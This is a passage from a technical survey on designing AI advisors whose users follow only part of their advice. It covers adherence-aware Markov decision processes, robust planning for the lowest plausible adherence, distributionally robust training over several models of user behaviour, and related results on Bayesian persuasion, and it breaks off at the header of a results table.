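Mixing the two policies can also help. If State 5 gives a reward of 2 per step instead of 0, the recommendation still returns 0.55 and usual practice 0.5, but a user who follows half of the advice gets 0.775, because each policy now corrects a mistake in the other. This is possible only because neither policy is optimal (the route 1, 2, 5 would return 1.05). In this model, deviating from an optimal recommendation can never improve the return.

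### When adherence does not change the advice

Finding the best recommendation for a known θ is no harder than solving an ordinary Markov decision process. The designer replaces the rewards and transition probabilities of each recommended action with a weighted average, giving weight θ to the action itself and 1 − θ to usual practice, and then applies standard methods. In the five-state example with δ = 0.5, State 4 is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and State 5 is worth 0. State 3 is worth half of 2, or 1, because both the best advice and usual practice lead to State 4. State 2 is worth 0.1 + θ, because the user goes on to State 4 only with probability θ. The AI should recommend State 2 only if this value is at least 1, which requires θ to be at least 0.9. Below that, it should recommend usual practice.

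So the best recommendation in the example takes only two forms over the whole range of θ. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, in general, the best recommendation changes at only finitely many values of θ and stays constant between them. This is because only finitely many policies assign one action to each state, and the return of each is a ratio of two polynomials in θ. Two different curves of this kind can cross only finitely often. The highest range always includes some values below 1, so the recommendation that is best under full adherence remains the best if users deviate rarely enough.

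A designer who misjudges θ therefore loses nothing if the true and assumed values are in the same range. Just outside the range the loss is small, because the two recommendations are equally good at the boundary. If the designer assumes 0.95 in the example and the true value is 0.85, the regret is about 0.02. The value of θ above which the full-adherence advice is best depends on the problem, however. With δ = 0.99, it is about 0.999.

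If the user's action affects only the immediate reward and not the next state, the decisions are independent and the best advice is the same for every positive adherence level θ. For example, when a doctor treats a series of unrelated patients, the result for a single decision applies to each patient separately. The decisions would no longer be independent if the patients drew on the same limited beds or budget.

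A weaker version of this holds within a sequence. If usual practice already achieves the highest possible return from some state onward, the AI can recommend usual practice from that state at any adherence level θ. The designer needs to account for θ only in states from which usual practice achieves less than the highest possible return.

Choosing the best recommendation for each θ also guarantees a return no lower than that of usual practice, because the return equals that of usual practice at θ = 0 and never decreases as adherence rises. Suppose adherence rises from 60% to 80%. The AI can give its earlier recommendation three-quarters of the time and recommend usual practice otherwise. Users then carry out the earlier recommendation 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the time, so the earlier return is still achievable. If the designer doesn't adjust the advice to θ, higher adherence can reduce the return,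 as it does in the example between θ = 0 and θ = 0.475.

### Planning for the lowest plausible adherence

Designers rarely know θ exactly, but they may be able to give a range, such as 0.6 to 0.9. The maximin objective selects the recommendation with the highest return under the least favorable θ in that range. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that this is the best recommendation for the lowest θ. If adherence is higher, the return is at least as high as planned.

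The proof is short. Let L be the lowest adherence level in the interval, and suppose it is above zero. Take the best recommendation for L, and let v(s) be the return from state s if users adhere at level L throughout. Let A(s) be the return if the user follows the advice in state s now, and B(s) the return if they fall back on usual practice now, with adherence at L from the next step on in both cases. Then

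v(s) = L × A(s) + (1 − L) × B(s).

The designer could have recommended usual practice in state s, which would have returned B(s). Since the designer chose the best recommendation, v(s) is at least B(s), and so A(s) is too. Following this advice is therefore at least as good as ignoring it in every state.

Now suppose adherence is θ > L at the current step and L afterwards. Some of the weight moves from B(s) to A(s), so the return is at least v(s). The same argument applies if adherence is higher at the next step too, then at the one after that, and so on. This is the standard policy-improvement argument, and it shows that the return with adherence θ at every step is also at least v(s). No other recommendation has a better worst case, because L is in the interval and no recommendation has a higher return there. (If L is zero, all recommendations tie at L, and the argument no longer singles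 out a safe one. Recommending usual practice is safe.)

In the five-state example with δ = 0.5, suppose adherence θ is between 0.92 and 1. The best recommendation for θ = 0.92 is to go through State 2, with the better advice in State 3. Its return rises steadily from 0.509 at θ = 0.92 to 0.55 at full adherence.

Under the theorem, the lowest θ gives the worst return for the optimal robust recommendation, where following the advice is never worse than ignoring it in any state. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe the theorem as holding for all policies, but their own example contradicts this. The recommendation in the table returns 0.35 at θ = 0.2 and 0.38 at θ = 0.8, but only 0.27 at θ = 0.475, so its worst point on the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 is in the middle. If a hospital simulates an existing advisor at the lowest plausible adherence and finds the result acceptable, the advisor's performance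 could still be unacceptable at higher adherence. The hospital would have to check the whole interval or optimize the advice again for the lowest value.

Planning for the lowest value can also be too cautious. If the interval in the example runs from 0.85 to 1, the maximin recommendation is usual practice, which returns 0.5 for every θ. If users follow every recommendation, the team misses a gain of 0.05. Recommending the route through State 2 would lose at most 0.02, at θ = 0.85. A designer who wants to keep the largest regret small would therefore choose the route through State 2 over usual practice.

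### Uneven adherence

Real users don't follow every kind of advice equally often. For example, practitioners may be more inclined to override an algorithm when a patient is in critical condition. The proof above handles each state and step separately, so it doesn't require adherence to be the same everywhere. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use this to cover users whose deviations are not random. They consider an adversary who tries to make the return as low as possible by setting the probability of following the advice, anywhere from θ to 1, separately for every state and step. The best recommendation and the worst-case return are the same as for users who adhere at level θ throughout. This holds even if the adversary has to be consistent over time, across states, or both, and whether the adversary chooses before or after seeing the advice.

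The designer therefore needs only a lower limit on adherence, not a model of how it varies. But the limit has to hold in every state. If a clinician follows 90% of the advice on routine cases and none on critical ones, the lower limit is zero, and the guaranteed return is no higher than that of usual practice. It is then better to estimate adherence separately for each state. The same blending calculation still gives the best recommendation, and raising adherence in every state never lowers the best return. Adherence may also depend on the recommended action, since a user is more likely to accept a dose close to the one they would have given. If usual practice is fixed for each state, this case is no harder to solve.

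The designer has to estimate users' usual practice, typically from a limited set of records. Instead of relying on a single estimate, the designer can specify a range of possible behavior for each state and optimize against the worst combination. This remains practical as long as what users do in one state doesn't restrict what they might do in another.

The problem becomes much harder when a user is willing to change their habits in at most k states and the designer wants to know how bad the result could be if the user picks the least favorable ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, even for a given recommendation, no efficient algorithm can approximate this worst case as closely as desired, unless P = NP. Following the advice in one state changes how often the user reaches the others, so the effect of each choice depends on all the rest, and the limit k prevents the designer from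 treating the states one by one. Their proof shows that a known hard problem from retail, choosing a limited number of products to display, can be restated as a problem about adherence. They also give an integer-programming formulation that solves the problem exactly, though the time needed can grow very quickly with the number of states. A user who will learn only a few new routines is arguably a more natural picture of a busy professional than one who decides at random at each step whether to follow the advice.

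### How much advice for full adherence loses in two test models

To look beyond the worst case, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet took two small models from earlier research, both with δ = 0.99. They calculated the loss from giving the advice that is optimal at full adherence instead of the best advice for each θ.

The first model is a machine that wears out through eight conditions, the last of which is broken. At each step, the operator either waits or repairs the machine. The machine earns 20 per step when working, 0 when broken, 18 during a normal repair, and 10 during a long one. If the operator always follows the advice, the best advice is to wait in the first four conditions and repair from the fifth on.

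The second example is a patient who moves among five health states and may die. The reward per step is 20 for a low drug dose, 15 for a medium one and 10 for a high one, because stronger treatment is more invasive. The reward for death is 0. At full adherence, the best advice is a low dose in the two healthiest states and a high dose in the other three.

| Model | Usual practice | Largest loss from assuming full adherence | Where the full-adherence advice does well |
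|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | never repair | 13.34% | best for θ ≥ 0.88 |
| Machine | repair only after a breakdown | 4.01% | about 0.5% below best for θ ≥ 0.35 |
| Patient | always a low dose | 6.52% | best for θ ≥ 0.82 |
| Patient | always a medium dose | 0.97% | best for θ ≥ 0.51 |
| Patient | always a high dose | almost 0 | best for θ ≥ 0.20 |

The advice is the same in every row for a given model, and only the habit that users fall back on differs. The loss is large when that habit is dangerous in bad states. The full-adherence plan can recommend waiting or a low dose because it is based on the assumption that the user will make a repair or give a high dose later. If the user may not do so, following the plan is riskier than that assumption implies. When the habit is already cautious, ignoring a recommendation does little damage, so assuming full adherence makes almost no difference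 to the outcome. A designer who can't measure θ can still learn a good deal by asking what users do in the worst states when they ignore the AI.

In a field experiment that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, merchants overrode about 71% of a tool's recommendations. At the corresponding adherence rate, θ = 0.29, the full-adherence advice would be the best in only one of the five settings. In the machine model with no usual repairs, θ matters most below about 0.20, where small changes can produce very different losses.

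The percentages are shares of the total return, most of which the team might earn without any advice, so a loss of 4% could be a small or a large part of what the advice was supposed to add. The models are also highly simplified, with ten states in one and six in the other. The simulated users follow the assumed mixture exactly, so the calculations measure the return lost by getting θ wrong when everything else about the behavior model is right.

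Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give a general bound on the loss, but it is weak. The bound is the product of θ/(1 − δ), a measure of how much the two recommendations differ, and the highest return from any state. The measure of difference is 2 whenever the recommendations differ in at least one state. With δ = 0.99 and θ = 0.5, the bound is then 100 times the highest return, although no advisor in these models can lose more than that return. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet acknowledge that the bound may not be tight, and recommend that developers calculate each system's performance across adherence levels before deploying it.

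### Learning adherence during use

An AI can estimate θ from what users do instead of assuming a value or an interval for it. *Learning to Make Adherence-aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines this with the option of not advising. In its model, the AI learns what to recommend and when, and gives advice only at critical moments. The paper reports better theoretical convergence than general-purpose reinforcement learning, which does not use the problem's structure, and strong results in experiments. In the mixture model, giving no advice has the same effect as recommending usual practice. The effects may differ with real users, who could pay more attention to each recommendation if they receive fewer and more important ones.

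Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, adapt a standard learning method. In Q-learning, the AI keeps an estimate Q(x, u) of the return from taking action u in state x, and corrects it after every step. It therefore doesn't need to know the transition probabilities in advance. If the action earns a reward r and leads to state x′, the adapted version moves Q(x, u) toward

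r + δ[θ̂ × max Q(x′, u′) + (1 − θ̂) × Q(x′, usual action)],

where the maximum is over all actions u′ available in x′, and θ̂ is the share of past recommendations that the user followed. Ordinary Q-learning uses only the maximum, which amounts to assuming full adherence from the next step on. The correction lowers the estimated value of actions that lead to states where the user's habits are bad.

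Faros and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct values if the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, shrinks at a suitable pace. They tested the method on simulated users with an adherence level θ of 0.7, in a model of a shop that orders stock and in a version of the machine-replacement problem. It earned a higher average reward than either ordinary Q-learning or usual practice. When they varied θ, the gain over usual practice was slight up to 0.5 and larger above it. However, the simulations used a learning rate of 0.9, which doesn't meet the conditions of the proof if it stays constant. The shop model also has many more states than the machine model, so it took far longer to settle. Its results are shown over 10,000 steps, or about 27 years for a shop that places one order a day, compared with 100 steps for the machine model.

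The method requires that the designer know usual practice in advance, that users always do the same thing in a given state when they ignore the advice, and that θ be constant. The first two conditions are needed to tell whether a user followed the advice. Even then, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out, an observer can't tell whether the user followed the advice when it coincides with usual practice. If the two coincide in half of all cases and true adherence is 0.4, counting every match as adherence gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. In the five-state example, the same error could make a true θ of 0.85 look like 0.92, and the AI would start recommending a route that does more harm than good.

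Counting only the cases where the AI's recommendation differs from usual practice removes this bias but creates another problem. When the AI's estimate of adherence is low, it often recommends usual practice, and those cases provide no new information about adherence. In the five-state example, the AI recommends usual practice in every state if its estimate is below 0.9, so a run of early overrides could leave the estimate permanently too low. To correct the estimate, the AI has to occasionally give advice that it rates as worse than usual practice, which is easy in a simulation but hard to justify with patients.

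The robust theorem makes learning easier because the designer needs only a lower limit on θ. If users followed the advice in 70 of 100 cases where it differed from usual practice, an approximate 95% interval for θ runs from 0.61 to 0.79. The designer can optimize for 0.61 and raise this figure as data accumulate. If θ is at least 0.61, the return will be at least what the designer planned for and no lower than that of usual practice.

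This works only while θ stays roughly constant, but trust in an advisor can grow or collapse. An average over the whole history reacts slowly: if users follow 900 of the first 1,000 recommendations and then only half of the next 100, the estimate is still 0.86. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest adapting existing methods for quantities that drift slowly or jump occasionally. They are more skeptical about modeling how the advice itself changes adherence. They conjecture that the calculation would be intractable for problems with many steps, and warn that any rule for updating θ based on a particular cause of non-adherence, such as distrust, could be misspecified.

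## Training for the worst case over many models of the user

A designer who is unsure how often users follow advice can optimize for the lowest plausible adherence level, because users who adhere more will do at least as well. For most other differences between users, designing for one extreme does not guarantee that other users will do as well. A user who accepts every recommendation and a user who accepts none depart from the assumed acceptance threshold in opposite directions, and an advisor that harms the first may make no difference to the second. The designer then has to weigh many models of user behavior against one another.

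### Four objectives

Suppose there are K types of user, and type k follows behavior model fₖ. As before, U(g, f) is the average team utility of advisor g among users who follow f, and g\*(f) is the best advisor for them. A designer who knows the share πₖ of each type can use the average objective:

maximize Σ πₖ U(g, fₖ).

In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin and colleagues suggest assuming a uniform distribution when part of the user model is unknown. The objective is still an average, and it treats all possibilities as equally common even though their frequencies are unknown.

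The maximin objective needs no shares, because it looks only at the type that fares worst with each advisor:

maximize minₖ U(g, fₖ).

The minimax-regret objective compares each type's result with the best that type could have had:

minimize maxₖ [U(g\*(fₖ), fₖ) − U(g, fₖ)].

The distributionally robust objective uses a set W of possible population mixes, each of which gives type k a share wₖ:

maximize min over w in W of Σ wₖ U(g, fₖ).

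If W contains only the mix π, this is the average objective. If W contains every possible mix, the worst mix consists entirely of the worst-served type, and the objective becomes maximin. Between these extremes, the worst mix for a given advisor is easy to find when W only caps each type's share. It gives the worst-served type the largest share its cap allows, then does the same for the next worst, until the shares add up to 1.

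The approach is much older than AI advisors. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The paper presents it as a compromise between two older methods. Stochastic programming relies on a single probability distribution, which may be wrong. Robust optimization uses no probabilities and optimizes for the worst single outcome, which can make it "overly conservative for practical applications".

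### Building the ambiguity set

The simplest ambiguity set is a list of user types, such as one who applies the threshold, one who accepts everything and one who accepts nothing. A second kind is a range of values for a parameter, such as all acceptance thresholds between 0.6 and 0.92.

A third kind of set starts from an estimated mix and includes every mix within a set distance of it. Suppose a hospital observes 200 doctors and classifies 60 of them, or 30%, as accepting everything. An approximate 95% interval for the true share runs from 24% to 36%, so the hospital could allow for a share of up to 36%. Kuhn and colleagues explain that the designer can shrink such a set as data accumulate, and that the robust objective then approaches the average objective for the true population. The designer can also widen the set to allow for a change in staff, since past data can't rule one out.

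Another option is to fix only some averages and allow every population of users that matches them. Kuhn and colleagues warn that very different distributions can share the same averages, so these sets always include implausible ones. This may not matter for a single accept-or-solve decision. If each user accepts advice at one rate above the confidence threshold and another below it, team utility is linear in the two rates and depends only on their population averages. Team utility is then the same whether 40% of users accept all low-confidence advice or every user accepts 40% of it. Over a sequence of decisions, the two populations can produce very different results, as with the doctors who follow either all of the advice or none.

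Some sets of user models describe how good a user's choices are instead of how the user makes them. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) considers a receiver of information who may take any action whose expected payoff is within δ of the best. In the running example, with a perfectly accurate but slow user (a = 1, λ = 0.5, β = 1), accepting is worth 2(q − 0.75) more than solving. If δ is 0.15, the user may either accept or solve when the stated confidence is between about 0.68 and 0.82, and chooses correctly outside that range. If the advisor is calibrated, the team's expected payoff on any case is at most 0.15 below what the better choice would give.

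### What each objective selects

The two calibrated advisors from the single-decision example show how much the objective matters. The standard advisor yields 0.68 with users who apply the threshold and 0.64 with users who accept everything, while the team-trained advisor yields 0.752 and 0.602, respectively.

| Objective | Standard | Team-trained | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 30% accept everything | 0.668 | 0.707 | Team-trained |
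| Maximin | 0.64 | 0.602 | Standard |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 0.072 | 0.038 | Team-trained |
| Distributionally robust, up to 50% accept everything | 0.66 | 0.677 | Team-trained |
| Distributionally robust, up to 80% accept everything | 0.648 | 0.632 | Standard |

Under the maximin objective, the designer gives up 0.072 with the assumed users to gain 0.038 with users who accept everything. Under minimax regret, the designer chooses the team-trained advisor because the 0.072 loss is larger than the 0.038 gain. Under the distributionally robust objective, the designer also chooses the team-trained advisor as long as the set of user distributions allows at most about 65% accept-everything users, the share at which the two advisors perform equally well.

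Adding a user who never accepts advice gives both advisors a worst case of 0.5, so the maximin objective no longer distinguishes them. The regret comparison stays the same, since no advisor could have helped that user.

The result changes again when the user models cover a range of thresholds. For any threshold between 0.6 and 0.92, the team-trained advisor still yields 0.752 and the standard advisor yields at most 0.68, so the team-trained advisor is better under all four objectives. Whether worst-case training leads back to the standard advisor therefore depends mainly on whether the designer considers accept-everything users plausible.

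### A training loop that reweights users

Real training involves countless possible advisors instead of two. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed an efficient method for a list of groups. Their groups were kinds of data, not kinds of user. In one task, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird against a land background. For user types, one round of the method would go as follows:

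1. Run the current advisor on a batch of past cases to get its recommendations and stated confidences.
2. Apply each type's behavior model to them and calculate that type's average team utility, Uₖ.
3. Multiply each type's weight wₖ by exp(−ηUₖ), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. Types with low utility gain weight.
4. Adjust the advisor slightly in the direction that raises the weighted sum Σ wₖUₖ.
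5. Repeat with the new weights.

In the two-advisor example, step 4 reduces to choosing the advisor with the higher weighted sum. With η = 1 and equal starting weights, the team-trained advisor leads at first, by 0.677 to 0.66. Users who accept everything do worse with it than threshold users do, so their weight rises to 54% after one round, 64.6% after four and 67.9% after five. The choice flips at 65.5%, so the loop switches to the standard advisor after the fifth round. Users who accept everything are still the worst served, so their weight keeps rising and the loop settles on the standard advisor, which is the maximin choice. A designer using a distributionally robust set that caps these users' share at 50% would cut their weight back to 50% after every round, and the loop would keep choosing the team-trained advisor.

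The loop can also minimize the largest regret if step 3 raises the weights of types with high regret instead of low utility. The designer must first train a separate advisor for each type to find the best possible result for that type. With only two advisors to choose from, this version keeps alternating between them, using the standard advisor about 35% of the time. This suggests assigning the standard advisor to a random 35% of users and the team-trained one to the rest, which is better than using either advisor alone. Average regret is then 0.025 for both types, compared with 0.038 for the less well-served type if everyone gets the team-trained advisor.

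Sagawa and colleagues prove that their loop approaches the best worst-case loss if the loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downward. The guaranteed bound on the gap from that best loss halves when the number of rounds quadruples. Team utility jumps at the threshold, so the proof doesn't cover it. The loss for Sagawa and colleagues' own networks was not convex either, but the method still worked on them. Bansal and colleagues considered a related idea, reweighting individual cases according to the advisor's output, but in their initial analysis this was prone to oscillation.

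If the losses are convex, a designer could replace the loop with a well-chosen set of fixed weights, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which the lowest achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but training on any fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

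Their experiments compared the loop with ordinary training and with sampling every group equally often.

| Task | Worst-group accuracy: ordinary | Equal sampling | Reweighting loop | Average accuracy: ordinary | Reweighting loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Hair color in portraits | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

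These gains appeared only when Sagawa and colleagues kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, by penalizing large parameters or stopping training early. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so the loop has nothing to correct. With default settings, worst-group accuracy on new portraits was 41.1% for both ordinary training and the loop.

An AI advisor could run into the same problem. If it is right with full confidence on every past case, threshold users and accept-everything users both get a team utility of 1, and the loop can't detect that the second group will suffer more from errors on new cases. Calculating each type's utility on held-out cases would reveal the difference. Sagawa and colleagues also had few examples of their rare groups, but that difficulty should be milder with user types because a designer can score every past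 case under every behavior model.

### Where the users do not accept

Step 4 needs a nonzero gradient, but team utility is flat where users solve cases alone. To address this, Bansal and colleagues started from a standard advisor and also tried a logarithmic version of the objective. The logarithmic version was still flat below the threshold and brought marginal gains at best.

Another remedy is to smooth the acceptance rule itself. In a model from economics called quantal response, people choose the better option more often, but not always. Applied to the accept-or-solve decision, it gives

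P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(1 + β)(q − c))),

where κ measures how rational the user is. At κ = 0 the user tosses a coin, and as κ grows the rule approaches the sharp threshold.

With κ = 10 and the earlier payoffs, users accept 12% of recommendations at a confidence of 0.65 and 27% at 0.70. If the recommendation is right, accepting pays 1 and solving pays 0.5, so raising the confidence from 0.65 to 0.70 increases expected team utility from 0.56 to 0.63. If it is wrong, lowering the confidence helps. Training therefore now rewards improvement on cases below the threshold. Far below it, changing the confidence again has almost no effect on expected utility, since users accept less than 1% of recommendations at 0.5. With κ = 2 they accept 27% at that confidence, so a designer could begin training with a low κ and raise it gradually.

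Smoothing works less well with ψ, the score in which Bansal and colleagues use the advisor's own probabilities in place of actual outcomes. Under ψ, accepting a correct recommendation made with 0.65 confidence is worth only 0.3, less than the 0.5 for the user solving the task, so training would lower the advisor's confidence. Smoothing also leaves an incentive to overstate confidence, because noisy users accept more of the advice worth accepting when the advisor sounds more confident. Including a user with a higher penalty for mistakes in the ambiguity set would work against this incentive.

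A varied population of users can have the same effect as an explicit smoothing formula. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0.55 and 0.95, a quarter of users accept at 0.65 and half at 0.75, so the average over users has a slope even though each user's rule is sharp. A user who accepts everything provides a slope on every case. Training against many behavior models may therefore be easier in this respect than training against one.

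### Advising a receiver whose rationality or beliefs are unknown

Economists have studied a related problem called Bayesian persuasion. A sender decides in advance what to reveal about the state of the world, and a receiver updates their beliefs and acts. The main difference from a team is that the sender and receiver may have different interests.

*Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2022) studies a sender who does not know the receiver's rationality level κ. The receiver has two options, such as buying a product or not. If the sender only wants the receiver to buy, whatever the product's quality, one policy always achieves at least half of what the sender could get by knowing κ. This policy sends a single message for all the better products, which makes a fully rational receiver just willing to buy, and reveals the quality of the rest. Even a very erratic receiver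 who gets that message buys half the time. Another policy, which also groups the worse products under a second message, does equally well with a fully rational receiver but lacks this guarantee.

The result reverses if the sender's payoff also depends on the state. Feng and colleagues give an example with two states in which no policy guarantees any fixed fraction of the best payoff, even if the sender knows that κ is above some minimum. The sender gains only when the receiver acts against their own interest, and how often that happens changes sharply with κ. For problems with two states, a guarantee is possible if κ is large enough and the sender knows it to within a constant factor. The guarantee weakens in proportion to that factor.

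Neither result transfers directly to a team. The positive result doesn't cover team utility, because team utility depends on whether the advice is right, and the negative example relies on opposed interests. A guarantee of one half would also be weak in practice, because in the two-advisor example, half of the team-trained advisor's gain over working alone is 0.126, which is more than the difference between the advisors.

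The sender may instead be unsure what else the receiver will learn. *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants the longest possible sentence. The defendant is innocent with probability 1/2, guilty of a misdemeanor with probability 1/4, and guilty of a felony with probability 1/4. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 2/3, and gives the maximum sentence if a guilty defendant is at least as likely to have committed a felony as a misdemeanor.

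If the judge hears only the prosecutor, the prosecutor's best plan is to call every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones guilty. This brings the probability of guilt to exactly 2/3, and the judge gives the maximum sentence three-quarters of the time. But a hostile witness can ruin the plan by occasionally revealing a felony. In all other cases the probability of guilt then falls just below 2/3, and the judge acquits. Full disclosure protects the prosecutor against this. So does a plan that identifies the innocent but doesn't distinguish felonies from misdemeanors, and this plan does better than full disclosure if no witness appears.

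Dworczak and Pavan therefore recommend a two-step rule. The sender first keeps only the policies with the best worst case, then picks whichever of them does best under the assumed conditions. For AI advisors, this rule breaks the tie that arises when the ambiguity set includes a user who never accepts. Both advisors then have a worst case of 0.5, so the choice goes to the team-trained one, which does better with the assumed user.

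### Whether worst-case training is too cautious

In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, training for the worst case lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points and raised accuracy in the worst group by 11 to 41 points. The small drop in average accuracy is some evidence against the most common complaint about worst-case objectives, which is that they sacrifice too much in likely conditions to protect against unlikely ones. But the result may not carry over to an ambiguity set of users, which can include types that hardly exist, because the groups in the experiments were known in advance and present in the data.

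*Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) gives an example in which maximin is clearly too cautious. A job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified, and decides how much the recruiter will learn. A short-term contract is worth 0.1 to the candidate, and a long-term contract is worth 1. The recruiter is almost indifferent between the two contracts for a qualified candidate, and the candidate doesn't know which one the recruiter prefers. The maximin policy blurs the evidence because this secures a short-term contract more often, but it gives up any chance of a long-term one. Its regret can be 0.4 or more, compared with less than 0.1 for full disclosure.

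Such examples are rare. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that in almost all persuasion problems with finitely many states and actions, very small uncertainty about the receiver's preferences makes very little difference to the sender, under either maximin or minimax regret. Problems arise when the sender relies on a receiver who is exactly indifferent. This is less of a concern in a team, because when a user is indifferent between accepting and solving, both options are equally good for the team.

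Maximin can also be uninformative. In the two-advisor example, it does not reflect the harm to users who accept everything if even one possible user cannot be helped by any advisor. Dworczak and Pavan's rule then selects the team-trained advisor, but it would do so even if that advisor's result with accept-everything users were only 0.51. A weighted sum of the assumed case and the worst case has the same problem. Minimax regret avoids it, and *Learning Against Nature* (2026), a study of how to interpret data of unknown reliability, uses minimax regret instead of maximin "to avoid the triviality of the latter".

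Minimax regret has its own defect, since adding an advisor nobody would pick can change which advisor it selects. Suppose the developer could also build an advisor that states a confidence of 0.838 on every case and is right that often. It yields 0.676 with both threshold and accept-everything users. The largest regrets are now 0.076 for the new advisor, 0.074 for the team-trained one and 0.072 for the standard one. The standard advisor therefore becomes the choice, although neither it nor the team-trained one has changed. The distributionally robust objective avoids this problem because it scores each advisor separately. With a moderate cap on the share of accept-everything users, it also gives a never-accepting type only as much influence as the designer thinks that type could have in the population. It therefore seems the best of the three robust objectives when the designer has some evidence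 about the mix of users, while minimax regret is more useful when there is none.

### Sets chosen by guesswork

That recommendation assumes the designer can say which mixes are plausible. If the set leaves out a type of user, the guarantee doesn't cover that type. The choice between advisors can also depend on whether the cap is 60% or 70%. Simulated users don't necessarily help. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) warns that simulators can underrepresent the behavior of some populations, and that assistants built with them may then fail those users.

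Data can narrow the set of user models. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the sender observes how a population of people with the receiver's preferences acted in response to messages the sender did not see. The sender then maximizes the worst case over every belief about the world that could explain those actions. A hospital could similarly keep every behavior model that fits its override logs. The data have to include users' actions. *Learning to Design Information* (2026) points out that a designer can't estimate a receiver's belief from records of outcomes alone, because the belief is subjective and may differ from the true frequencies.

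When an advisor interacts with the same user repeatedly, learning how that user behaves may replace guarding against the worst case. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) studies a receiver whose bias is unknown and obtains a bound on total regret that grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The bound barely grows, but it applies to a single receiver with a stable bias. An advisor used by hundreds of people who come and go has to be effective before it has learned how each of them behaves.

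### Users who change with the advisor

An ambiguity set of fixed behavior models leaves out users whose behavior depends on which advisor they have. Suppose people become less careful when an advisor's high-confidence advice is usually right, so that 60% of users come to accept everything from the team-trained advisor but only 30% do from the standard one. The team-trained advisor then yields 0.752 − 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.662, and the standard one yields 0.68 − 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.668. A designer who assumes that up to 60% of users accept everything from either advisor would choose the team-trained one, by 0.662 to 0.656, and get 0.006 less than the standard one would have yielded. The team still gets the guaranteed 0.662, but the comparison is wrong because it assumes that both advisors face the same set of users.

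One reply is to include rules for how users respond to the advisor in the set of user models. For example, a user might follow the AI less the more often it contradicts them on cases where they feel sure. The training loop can still calculate each type's utility in step 2, but every change to the advisor now also changes the behavior models, which makes convergence harder to ensure.

The other response is to keep updating the set of user models. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes the same difficulty for simulators trained on recorded conversations. As the assistant changes, it produces conversations unlike the recordings, and the simulator becomes unreliable. The paper discusses starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns, using simulators that estimate their own uncertainty, and retraining the simulators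 on new data from each version of the assistant. Short simulations limit the errors, but they prevent the assistant from learning habits whose benefits come later, such as asking a clarifying question.

### What researchers have built

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have trained an advisor for team utility with a distributionally robust objective over behavior models, although the components exist separately. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) includes a robust variant of team training, but it protects against changes in the cases, not in the users. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) trains an advisor for team performance by estimating the probability that a person will accept a contradicting recommendation on a given case. Both this method and the personalized advisors of Wolczynski and colleagues rely on estimates of user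 behavior instead of guarding against a set of behavior models.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, reverse the roles. In their model the user does not know how informative the AI is, and wants a way of using it that never does worse than ignoring it. Let δ be the smallest covariance between the AI's signal and the truth that the user considers possible, and γ the largest covariance between the AI's errors and the user's own. When the user forecasts a quantity and pays for squared error, a safe way to use the AI exists if and only if

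γ < δ × (share of the variance in the user's own signal that is noise).

If δ is 0.3 and a third of the variance is noise, γ must be below 0.1. Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated in forecasting and social science data, which makes the condition hard to meet. A user who never accepts advice may therefore be cautious rather than irrational, and a developer might persuade that user to accept advice by training the AI to make different mistakes from people's.

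The closest test of training on a mix of users comes from AI agents that handle bookings and customer requests. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made simulated users harder to serve by deleting some of their sentences before the agent saw them. On a booking benchmark with 40% of sentences marked for deletion, an agent trained on clear users succeeded on 74.6% of tasks, and one trained on a mix of clear and unclear users succeeded on 77.8%. Repeated runs of a single setup differed by up to 6.1 points, so the 3.2-point gain from the mix was within noise. The training aimed at average performance and gave no extra weight to the users the agent served worst. Bao and colleagues got a clearer improvement, to 81.5%, by changing how the agent learned which of its turns had contributed to success.

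## Simulations of advisors with modelled users

The amount a designer can lose by using a wrong behavior model depends partly on how much team training gains when the model is right. Bansal and colleagues made the first measurements in 2021, training linear classifiers and small neural networks on two synthetic and four real datasets. The simulated user had the same parameter values as in the earlier examples (a = 1, λ = 0.5, β = 1), which give a threshold of 0.75. For the linear classifiers, team training changed the results as follows, averaged over 50 random splits of the data.

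| Dataset | Standard advisor's accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in expected utility | Change in empirical utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
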